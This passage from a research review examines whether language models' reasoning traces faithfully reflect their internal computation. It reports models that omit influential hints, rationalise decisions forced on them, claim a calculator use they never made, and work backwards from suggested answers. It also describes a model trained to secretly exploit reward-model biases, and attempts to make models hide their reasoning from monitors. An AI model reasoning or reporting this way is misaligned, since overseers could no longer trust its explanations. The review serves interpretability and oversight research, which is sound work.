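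The findings also depend on which part of a response the investigator reads. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched separately for hint-related words in the trace and in the reply. In 55.4 percent of cases they appeared only in the trace, and in 11.8 percent they appeared in neither. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, used such words in 93 percent of its traces and in none of its replies. People who can't see the raw trace would therefore miss most of the evidence that a hint had influenced the answer. But the word lists included ordinary terms such as "source" and "evaluation", so some matches probably had nothing to do with hints.

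A trace that doesn't mention the hint is incomplete, but the model may still have used the steps it did write. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to write arguments for answer (A), and those arguments might then determine its choice. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, by Zaman and Srivastava, raises this objection and argues that a trace inevitably leaves things out because it compresses computation spread across a whole network into prose. Zaman and Srivastava found that in some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they had a larger budget for reasoning.

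Their title responds to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which warns against treating reasoning traces as explanations and estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers that used traces did so. The warning holds even if the omissions are innocent. An argument that leaves out the professor will mislead someone who wants to know why a model chose (A), whether or not the argument also influenced the choice.

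### The same comparison asked both ways

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then whether the salt flat is south of the river. The right answers are no and yes. The model answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts. In the example they print, it wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. But it also answered no to the second question in 126 of 200 attempts, writing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

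Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the model was biased towards answering no from the start and produced an argument to fit. They counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general bias towards yes or no on similar questions. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5 percent of the 4,834 pairs, R1 on 0.37 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it wrote a long trace, on two pairs, or 0.04 percent.

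The same Claude model had not mentioned three quarters of the hints that influenced it. The two results are compatible, partly because Chen and colleagues calculated their percentage only from cases in which a hint had changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues included every pair, many of which a model could easily answer correctly.

Comparing the pairs also can't show when a consistent trace had no effect on the answer. A model that recalled the right answer immediately and then wrote an unnecessary argument for it would pass. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that consistent behaviour is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A contradiction doesn't always prove that the trace was a rationalisation either, because changing the order of the names might change which facts the model recalls. However, Arcuschin's team found signs of the bias in the networks' activity before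 the reasoning began, which supports their interpretation.

### Changing one step

To measure the causal effect of a step, researchers can alter the step and see whether the answer changes. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, made small random changes to the numbers in a step, stopped the trace there and asked the model for its answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score for a step is

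½ (|a − b| + |c − d|)

where each letter is the probability that the model gives its original answer. For a and b the earlier steps are intact, and for c and d they are altered. The step itself is intact for a and c and altered for b and d.

Suppose a model works out that Brad gets 20 dollars and Jeff gets 80, then adds the two amounts as a check. With the earlier steps intact, altering the check might lower the probability of answering 80 only from 0.99 to 0.97, because those steps already contain the answer. With the earlier steps altered, the probability might be 0.70 with a correct check and only 0.10 with an altered one. The check's score is the average of the two differences, ½ (0.02 + 0.60), or 0.31, whereas the first comparison alone would have made the check look useless.

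Zhao and colleagues called a step "decorative" if it scored 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, three large, recent models wrote many decorative steps: nearly 60 percent for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. The steps that mattered were mixed in with the decorative ones, so a reader couldn't skip to the useful part. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps, it solved nearly as many problems as before, but deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered its accuracy.

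In some cases, the model wrote a correct verification but didn't use it, and gave a wrong answer based on an error earlier in the trace. Zhao and colleagues got the model to use the verification by shifting the network's activity at that step, and it recovered the right answer in up to 51 percent of cases.

However, the score may make some useful steps look decorative. The model has to answer immediately after the step, so an early step in a long calculation can score near zero because the model can't yet reach the answer with or without it. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average. The method also misses a step that works by prompting a better step later. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as an approximation that may not capture every causal path.

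In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) used a simpler test that also works on models whose internals are secret. They deleted one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time and asked for the answer again. On the school word problems collected by Cobbe and colleagues, deleting a sentence changed the answer 88 percent of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini but only 5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

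Both figures are hard to interpret. If a solution states Brad's share twice, either sentence can be deleted without harm, and if it states the share once, the model may be able to work it out again. So a low figure doesn't show that the model originally reached its answer without using the text. A high figure may show only that the model handles gaps badly, since most people could finish a short worked solution with one line missing. Because OpenAI hides o4-mini's raw trace, the deleted sentences must have come from the explanation in its visible response.

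In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), researchers replaced the network's internal activity at the position of a step with activity that represented a different value, having worked out in advance which new answer should follow. This test is stricter than checking only whether the answer changes, since a damaged trace can produce many different wrong answers. Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer for 76.9 percent of steps, compared with 11.3 percent when the substitutions were made at random positions. Editing the text of the same problems produced the predicted answer in 88.2 percent of cases.

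The paper concludes that text edits overstate faithfulness, especially on the easiest problems, where the gap between text edits and activity substitution reached 20 points. Some of that gap may arise because substitution misses some real dependence. Substituting activity at a fact in the question itself, which the model surely needed, changed the answer as predicted only 83 percent of the time.

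### Answers that appear before the trace ends

If a model settles on its answer early in the trace, the later steps can't have helped to produce it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used three methods to test whether this happens in R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts the model's final answer from the network's activity. They also interrupted the trace and made the model answer at once. Finally, they had another language model read the trace so far and report which answer, if any, the trace had reached.

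On MMLU questions, many of which mainly test recall, the probe and the interrupted model gave the eventual answer accurately almost from the start, but the reader of the trace couldn't identify it until much later. On a history question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was above 90 percent before R1 wrote anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative".

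On the harder GPQA questions, by contrast, all three methods started at low accuracy and improved gradually. The researchers measured the gap between how fast the probe's accuracy rose during the trace and how fast the reader's did. A gap of zero means the network's activity and the text revealed the answer at the same pace. For R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. GPT-OSS showed a smaller contrast, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so its text lagged behind its internal activity even on GPQA.

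Boppana and colleagues also counted the places where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or wrote something like "aha". On MMLU, these appeared 4.5 times per hundred steps in most traces, but only 2.0 times in traces where the probe was at least 90 percent confident throughout. This is some evidence against Kambhampati and colleagues' suggestion that "aha" reflects no change in the model, but it is limited because the words did not reliably appear just before or after a shift in the probe's prediction.

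Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a decision instead of an answer. Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B had to either call an outside tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Before the model wrote any of its trace, a probe could already tell the two outcomes apart with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe's early predictions matched those at the end of the trace more than 80 percent of the time, so the trace may have changed some decisions.

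The researchers then pushed the network's activity towards one decision or the other. At the strongest settings, this reversed 11 to 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model, the set of questions and the direction. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool controlled the volume. Qwen normally wrote that it couldn't play music. When pushed towards using a tool, it wrote that the user might want the song, that the tool was for volume, and that the correct action was therefore to set the volume to 100. Of 58 such reversals on one set of questions, two judge models both classified 53 as relying on invented facts or intentions.

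The explanations resemble those of the people in the photograph experiment, who gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. But the researchers intervened on the model both before and while it wrote its trace. The experiment therefore shows that a model can rationalise, in its trace, a decision forced on it from outside. It is weaker evidence that models do the same when undisturbed, and both models tested are small.

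Another weakness of early-answer probes is that they may pick up the information a model needs to write the next name instead of a decision. That information must be present in the model's activity just before it writes the name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained one probe to predict the next candidate a model would mention and another to predict its final answer. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several possible answers and looked at traces that named a wrong candidate first. Just before that name, the first probe identified the wrong candidate 97 percent of the time, while the second identified the final answer 22 percent of the time, barely above the 19 percent expected from guessing.

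This doesn't overturn *Reasoning Theater*. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with a different kind of probe, the final answer was much easier to read than the next mention. Boppana and colleagues also got early answers without a probe, by interrupting the model. But an answer that can be read early may be only the leading candidate. On one question about Python, R1's leading answer was initially the one that was right for version 2. At step 38, R1 identified that the question specified version 3, and both its trace and the probe's prediction changed.

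### Answering without a trace

The most direct test of whether a model needs its trace is to remove it. Some problems should then become impossible, since the theory of filler tokens implies that a long series of dependent steps has to pass through written text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps, and calculates upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models. An upper limit rules out some hidden reasoning, but it doesn't show how much of the permitted depth a model has learned to use.

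In practice, removing the reasoning trace can greatly reduce accuracy. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tested three models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with and without a trace. The trace raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on school word problems and MATH. As problems required more sequential steps, accuracy fell steadily without the trace but stayed roughly level with it. The trace was unnecessary on tasks the network could handle in one pass.

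*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports an even sharper result for problems like the long series of rearrangements that dots shouldn't help with. Small networks with a trace solved these problems perfectly at every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased it. Open-weight reasoning models also fell back to their baseline when they had no trace.

A model can score poorly without a trace simply because it has little practice at answering directly. Basu and Chakraborty found that a trace raised Kimi-K2.5's score on school word problems from 2 to 96 percent, although deleting any single sentence changed the answer only 1 percent of the time. They infer that the model needs the structure of a trace but not its particular steps. Yet without a trace, the same model also scored 3 percent at deciding whether film reviews were positive or negative, where guessing would give about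 50. A score that far below chance suggests that the model failed to give usable answers. Basu and Chakraborty tried several answer formats without success and concluded that the model couldn't work without its steps, but this doesn't explain why it did worse than guessing.

Models have become able to do more without a reasoning trace. In December 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* how long a math problem must take a person before a model that has to answer immediately fails half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, the answer was about three and a half minutes, and the figure had been doubling roughly every nine months. A language model estimated the human times, so the trend is more informative than the exact number of minutes. If the trend has continued, the figure would now be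 close to nine minutes.

Removing the trace can also improve the hint test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, pointed out in August 2025 that the usual hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything. For its study *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was an email exchange which revealed that the answer was four more than the solution to a riddle about a donkey eating pasta. The researchers attached the clues to mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, not multiple choice, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue.

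METR measured how often models could decode each clue without writing a reasoning trace. It then examined 21,272 responses in which a model had used a clue too complex to decode that way. The trace plausibly omitted both the decoding steps and any mention of the clue in only three of them. The models were Claude Opus 4, a large Qwen model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had done badly on the original hints.

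METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the problems and traces, without the clues, and asked whether the model that wrote each trace had solved the problem honestly. o3 flagged 99.3 percent of the responses that had used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4 percent of those that hadn't. Detection was nearly as good for simple clues, which the traces often didn't mention. A trace is suspicious if it jumps to an answer after failing to derive it, whatever explanation it includes.

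METR had to use an unusual prompt to make models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85 percent of the time. The prompt may also have made the models more likely to write about the clues. METR and a partner company looked for prompts that would make models hide their reasoning, and METR reports that the results held up against these modest attempts.

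### What each test counts as faithful

METR's near-perfect figure depends on what it calls relaxed faithfulness, which a trace satisfies if it either mentions the clue or shows every major step in working it out. Anthropic uses a strict definition, under which the trace must acknowledge the clue. In METR's example, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". Suppose a model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7 to get 23. The trace fails the strict test because it misstates where the calculation came from, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows the calculation accurately. When METR applied the strict test to its own data, the models did not reliably pass, even on complex clues.

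Tests of individual steps measure something different. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) distinguishes the earlier steps that a model relies on when it writes a later one from the steps that would logically justify it. A model can write a proof with every necessary step and still get the conclusion from memory.

The claim that a model depends on its trace is similarly ambiguous. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates two questions that earlier tests tended to combine: whether the model needs the trace to reach its answer, and whether an error in the trace leads it to a wrong answer. A model that doesn't need the trace could still follow an error in it. For example, it could solve Jeff and Brad's problem without writing anything, yet answer 100 after reading "Brad gets 25 dollars" in its own trace.

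Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unfaithful 75 percent of the time in one study and 0.04 percent in another. Both figures may be correct, because the first measures how often the model fails to disclose an influence on its answers and the second measures how often it contradicts itself. Neither figure estimates how many of the model's reasoning steps contributed to its answers.

### Whether difficulty explains the results

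Many of these findings fit the idea that models rely more on their traces for problems they can't solve without them. A model can use a remark about a professor without writing about it, because the remark takes no working out. When a clue is encoded, the model has to decode it, and the steps nearly always appear in the trace. The model's answer can be detected early in the trace on recall questions and later on graduate science questions.

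The difficulty that matters is how hard a question is for the particular model. Boppana and colleagues compared R1 with smaller models distilled from it on the same MMLU questions, and found that a probe could predict R1's answers earliest. The many idle steps on MATH also make sense if most of those problems are easy for recent models. The account is also consistent with Arcuschin and colleagues' low rates on simple comparisons, because a model that can answer without its trace may still write one that agrees with its answer.

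Two results fit this pattern less well. Arcuschin and colleagues also tested models on hard mathematics problems and found traces that reached the right answer through an obviously illogical step presented as rigorous. When they showed the same model that step separately, it classified the step as illogical. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less as problems got longer. The share that passed fell from 68 percent on two-step problems to 30 percent on six-step problems, while Qwen3-4B's stayed fairly level.

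Both exceptions may involve problems at or beyond the limit of what the model can solve even with a trace. If so, the account needs an upper limit on difficulty as well as a lower one. A trace would matter most on problems that a model can solve only by writing out steps. On easier problems the model may not need it, and on harder ones the model may be guessing despite writing one. METR's test couldn't have detected the upper limit, because it included only clues that the model solved at least 95 percent of the time with a trace.

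Even within these limits, a model could need its written reasoning but write it in a private shorthand. METR's results suggest that the models it tested mostly used words in their ordinary sense when decoding clues. Those models were trained largely on human text, and the theory doesn't guarantee the same result for models that have moved further away from such text.

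## What the computation inside a model looks like

Altering a trace can show whether an answer depends on it, but not what the network does between one written token and the next. To find that out, interpretability researchers study activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes each token. Their best-known finding is about school arithmetic.

### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from 2024, completes "36+59=". The model uses two paths in parallel. One adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets about 92. The other uses only the last digits, and has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

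The two paths can produce the right answer without carrying a one, because the estimate covers the whole sum and so already includes the ten that a pupil would carry. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so if the estimate is off by less than five, the nearest of them is the right answer. Here the estimate is 92, which is three away from 95 and seven away from 85. Each path makes the outputs that fit it more likely, and 95 fits both, so the network reaches 95 without a separate step to find the nearest number.

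When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the sum again within this conversation and found the same two paths. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from text in which people describe it, while a separate training process shaped the circuits that add. The model described a valid method for getting 95, but not the method it had used. It gave this account after the answer, so the account is comparable to a shopper's explanation of a choice of stockings rather than to thinking aloud.

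The evidence for the two paths is an attribution graph, a diagram of how parts of a network's activity influenced one another in producing a single output token. Lindsey and colleagues thought the network's own units were too hard to interpret because one unit often has several unrelated functions, so they trained a "replacement model", described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. It approximates the output of those units using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time.

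Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it. For arithmetic, they plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 appears as a grid of dots. To build a graph for a given prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later features and the output, discard the weak links and group similar features by hand. Whatever the stand-in model fails to reproduce appears in the graph as an error term that researchers cannot interpret.

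Because the graph describes the stand-in, the researchers check it by changing activity in the original network. In one check, the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It can work out the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, and the feature for 6 plus 9 was active here too. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

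The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published examples are the successes. A graph also treats the network's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, as given, so it can't show why the network used one token and ignored another. The lack of a carried one in the graph is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the network doesn't carry.

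### Working that was real, made up or fitted backwards

Lindsey and colleagues also traced steps that the model wrote before its answer. One problem required the square root of 0.64. The model wrote 0.8, and the graph showed that it had found this by taking the square root of 64.

Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model couldn't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the value was apparently a guess. The network may have used statistical knowledge that the graph didn't capture, for example that cosines of random numbers are most often close to 1 or −1.

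The researchers then told the model that a person had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The problem multiplied the cosine by 5, so the model wrote 0.8 for the cosine, the value that would give 4. According to the graph, it had worked backwards from the suggested 4, using the fact that the next step was to multiply by 5. Suppressing the features for either number, or for division by 5, moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model wrote working that led to those instead. But in the square root problem, it reached the right answer whatever the person had suggested.

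This finding goes further than the experiments with planted hints, which mostly showed that traces leave out an influence on the answer. Here the suggested answer produced the written step, so the trace reversed the real order of the computation. This may still be human-like, since a pupil who looks up an answer at the back of the book and invents working to match does much the same.

### Steps that never reach the page

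A network can also take several steps without writing any of them. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered Austin. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer became Sacramento. The network also had direct links from Dallas to Austin, so it used a remembered association alongside the two-step route.

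Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such steps with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words a network's current activity makes it more likely to write, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculate

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Here h_layer is the list of numbers that represents a token at that layer, and h_final is the corresponding list at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first list changes the second. Averaging over 1,000 prompts removes effects specific to one context. Multiplying h_layer by J and applying the network's usual final step gives a ranking of words.

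Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it answered correctly without writing any steps. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's ranking at successively deeper layers, and experiments that altered the activity at those layers confirmed the order. A pupil would calculate the same values. But the lens doesn't show how the model got from 4 + 17 to 21, and the model may have used separate paths for the sum's size and its last digit.

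Gurnee and colleagues also tried to change unspoken steps. One prompt asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the network's activity changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Opus 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a related experiment, swaps between number words often failed. Either the network represents small numbers in some other form, or the lens reads them from the wrong place.

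When the researchers removed the strongest word-like representations from Claude Sonnet 4.5, its scores on school word problems fell much less if it could write out its reasoning than if it had to answer directly. They interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold in its activations.

The lens results may also help explain why a model's account of its method can be wrong. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage, it breaks lines at about the right width, but no numbers appear in the lens. When the researchers asked it for the length of a line in one test, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Raising those numbers by 20 changed the answer to 65, but the same change had no effect on where the model broke lines when continuing the text. If a network can use one set of representations to perform a skill and another to report on it, it could say it carries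 the one when it actually adds in a different way.

*Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1* (2024), an earlier study by Tian Ye and colleagues, found another kind of unwritten work in small networks trained from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems. Before a network wrote its first step, the researchers could use probes to identify which quantities the answer required. They could also identify how quantities the answer didn't require depended on one another. People, by contrast, usually start from the question and work out only what it requires. As with other probe results, this shows that the information was present, not that the network used it.

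### Digits on a prism and symbols in a vector

Networks can represent numbers in ways that schools don't teach. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) cites a transformer trained on multiplication in which the ten digits form a pentagonal prism. The prism has two five-cornered faces, so one could, for example, hold the odd digits and the other the even digits, each arranged in a ring. A ring suits last digits better than a number line because they return to 0 after 9.

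An unfamiliar geometry can still encode a familiar structure. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether networks represent problems as symbols in definite positions, as traditional theories of reasoning do. Simply adding up the representations of 4, 7 and a minus sign wouldn't distinguish 4 − 7 from 7 − 4. One solution is to combine each symbol with its position before adding:

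W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is a list of numbers for a symbol, and each r is a list for its position, or role. The operation ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, which links the symbol to its position. W and b convert the total into the format the network uses.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b as it read problems such as −2 + 3 × −4. They then replaced the network's representations of the problem with the formula's output at every layer and let the model answer. They tested six tasks, covering arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar, and average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points in any of them. They also edited single symbols. For example, changing the 3 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8 percent of the time. The average over 31 types of edit was 90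 percent.

These edits show that the model relies on something like symbols in positions. They don't show how it multiplies 3 by −4 once it has represented the problem, and McCoy and colleagues say they are not explaining how the network produces the structure. The researchers also chose the possible roles in advance. Yale's publicity for McCoy's research, relayed in Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026), went further. The article also includes McCoy's comparison to a pointillist painting, whose dots form a pattern only from a distance. That comparison fits the finding better than the headline does, because a pocket calculator also keeps track of which number comes first, and it doesn't reason like a human.

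### Translating activations into words

Reading an attribution graph takes a trained researcher an hour or two. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a quicker method that uses two modified copies of the model. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it in English. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. If h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, the reward for the description is

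−‖h − ĥ‖²

so a description earns more the closer the reconstruction comes. Reinforcement learning improves the writer, while ordinary supervised training improves the reader. The finished descriptions allowed the reader to recover 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

This reward doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. The descriptions are in normal English largely because both copies were first trained on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, and because a penalty discouraged drift. In some early runs without that initial training, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. In this small example, reinforcement learning rewards text for what it achieves, and the text's human form comes from the starting model.

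In one case, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, and the model later attended more strongly to this early answer than to the tool's result.

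The second method was necessary because the descriptions contain many false claims, including quotations from text that isn't there. Their general themes are more reliable than their details, particularly when the same theme recurs over several tokens. Even a perfect description would only tell us what an activation contains at one point, not the algorithm that produced it. An autoencoder's description might have included the number 95, but it couldn't have shown the two paths.

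### Circuits in a model trained with rewards

None of this work isolates what reinforcement learning does to a network's circuits. The closest case is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other Anthropic researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. They first trained it on documents about a fictional study, which listed supposed biases in the programs that score models' answers during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then used supervised training and reinforcement learning to teach the model to exploit most of these biases and not to disclose that it was doing so.

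Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested. Outside the format of a conversation, the same messages activated it only once. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed to this answer, but a stronger path led directly from ordinary cooking features to chocolate. The model had apparently learned both a general strategy for getting high scores and a habit of mentioning chocolate.

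A reward for an answer can therefore strengthen more than one way of producing it. The experiment can't show how much of either path came from reinforcement learning, and the training rewarded biased behaviour instead of correct solutions. Still, it illustrates why we can't tell from better scores alone which computation has improved.

### Different circuits and the same procedure

The 36 + 59 case compares a partial map of the model's circuits with the method that schools teach and that people say they use. Nobody has a comparable map of a person doing this sum, so the case is not clear evidence that the model adds differently from people.

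People also mix estimates with remembered facts. Someone might know that 6 + 9 is 15, reject 75 at a glance as too small, or add 60 and take away 1. Lindsey and colleagues consider the model's strategy different from standard human methods, except that many people have also memorised the table of one-digit sums.

A pupil who adds by carrying must finish the ones before the tens, whereas the network works on the last digit and the overall size of the sum in parallel. No known part of the network's activity represents the carried ten. In Marr's terms, the pupil and the network differ in algorithm, not only in the hardware that runs it.

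A model's computation resembles a person's reasoning more closely on longer problems. Two systems with different parts can follow the same procedure if their steps correspond and changing a step has the corresponding effect in each. The sequence 21, 42, 49 and the step from Dallas to Texas both come close to meeting this standard, though the circuits that connect one step to the next may be quite unlike a person's.

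Writing out the steps can bring a model's method even closer to a person's. If a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" and then uses that 1 to work out the tens, it has carried, even if it got the 15 in a way no pupil would. If it wrote the same words after the answer, they would describe carrying that it hadn't done.

Mistakes could help distinguish the two methods of addition. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, but can't make that mistake on 36 + 53 = 89, which requires no carrying. A network with a poor estimate could answer 79 or 99 for 36 + 53, because its other path would supply the final 9.

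## How models and people compare in effort, errors and judgement

Psychologists infer people's methods from their mistakes and response times, because nobody can trace the circuits a person uses to add 36 and 59. Sternberg, for example, timed people as they searched their memory for a letter. Models make mistakes too, and the length of a reasoning trace is a rough counterpart to a person's response time, so several groups of researchers have given people and reasoning models the same problems.

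### Response times and trace lengths

The best-known comparison is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, which Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues published in November 2025. They used seven kinds of problem: sums in digits, sums in words, syllogisms, judgements about whether statements are consistent, puzzles about relations (such as who is taller), questions about everyday causes, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking* (2025), the researchers timed people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's running time depends more on hardware than on effort.

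Problems that took people longer also led to longer reasoning traces. For DeepSeek-R1, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.57 between trace length and people's response time among problems of the same kind. Across the seven kinds of problem, the correlation between average trace length and average response time was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

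The correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from only seven pairs of averages. Even if the seven kinds of task were a random sample of reasoning tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.80 to nearly 1. The tasks also range from short sums, which took both people and models the least effort, to ARC puzzles, which took the most. Any measure that rises from the sums to the puzzles, such as the amount of material to take in, would probably correlate well with people's times.

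A model's average effort can also match people's across kinds of problem without matching it on individual problems. Suppose people take 4, 5 and 6 seconds on three sums, and a model writes 120, 100 and 80 tokens. People then take 60, 70 and 80 seconds on three grid puzzles, and the model writes 6,000, 5,000 and 4,000 tokens. The model writes far more for the kind of problem that takes people longer, but within each kind it writes least for the problem that takes them longest. R1 did not generally behave like this, since the correlation between its trace length and people's times on problems of the same kind was 0.57. The square of that is 0.32, so trace length accounts for roughly a third of the variation in those times. Some of the remaining variation is presumably due to chance.

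Fedorenko told MIT News that the convergence between models and people was striking because developers don't care whether their models solve problems as people do. She and de Varda did not claim that the models recreate human intelligence, and they still wanted to know whether models represent information as the brain does. De Varda also doubted that the real computation takes place in the words of the trace, since traces often contain errors or nonsense and still end in a right answer.

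### The dispute over what the match means

The journal, PNAS, published three critical letters over the following months. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, changed how much GPT-OSS-120B wrote on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed the trace. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. On a set of 12 sums, the model wrote about as much for two-digit numbers as for one-digit numbers, although people took longer on the two-digit sums.

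Vankov and colleagues suspect that the models learned from demonstrations that were longer for harder problems. A model could then write more whenever a problem looks hard, without using the extra text to solve it.

Their result on accuracy fits the earlier evidence that models don't need a trace for problems that are easy for them, and suggests that the extra tokens were often unnecessary for a right answer. But the correlation measures only how much a model writes, which can increase with difficulty even if the model could have managed without the text. People might also do just as well on easy sums if they had to hurry.

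Hu and Wang summarise the other two letters. Yueqing Hu, the first author of their study, had argued that traces may be "performative scaffolding", meaning text that shapes what the model writes next without faithfully representing its computation. In that case, the length of a trace may not measure mental effort at all. Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave similarly without sharing a mechanism. Both take longer to cover a greater distance, but timing them wouldn't show that they move in different ways.

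In their replies, de Varda and colleagues argued that the match is real but lies at what they call the rational level, not the algorithmic one. In Marr's terms, people and models both respond to the demands a problem places on any solver, though they may take different steps to solve it. They also argued that a trace, like a person's verbal report, can be useful without being a transparent record of computation.

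The evidence supports this modest claim better than it supports a claim about shared procedures. Timing can tell algorithms apart, as it did in Sternberg's experiment, only when the algorithms would take different amounts of time. But nearly any method of reasoning takes longer on a harder problem.

### Where the match holds and where it fails

If the match between models and people comes from the demands of the problems, it should extend to small differences in difficulty that affect most ways of solving them. It should also weaken when a task is hard for people because of something specific to human minds.

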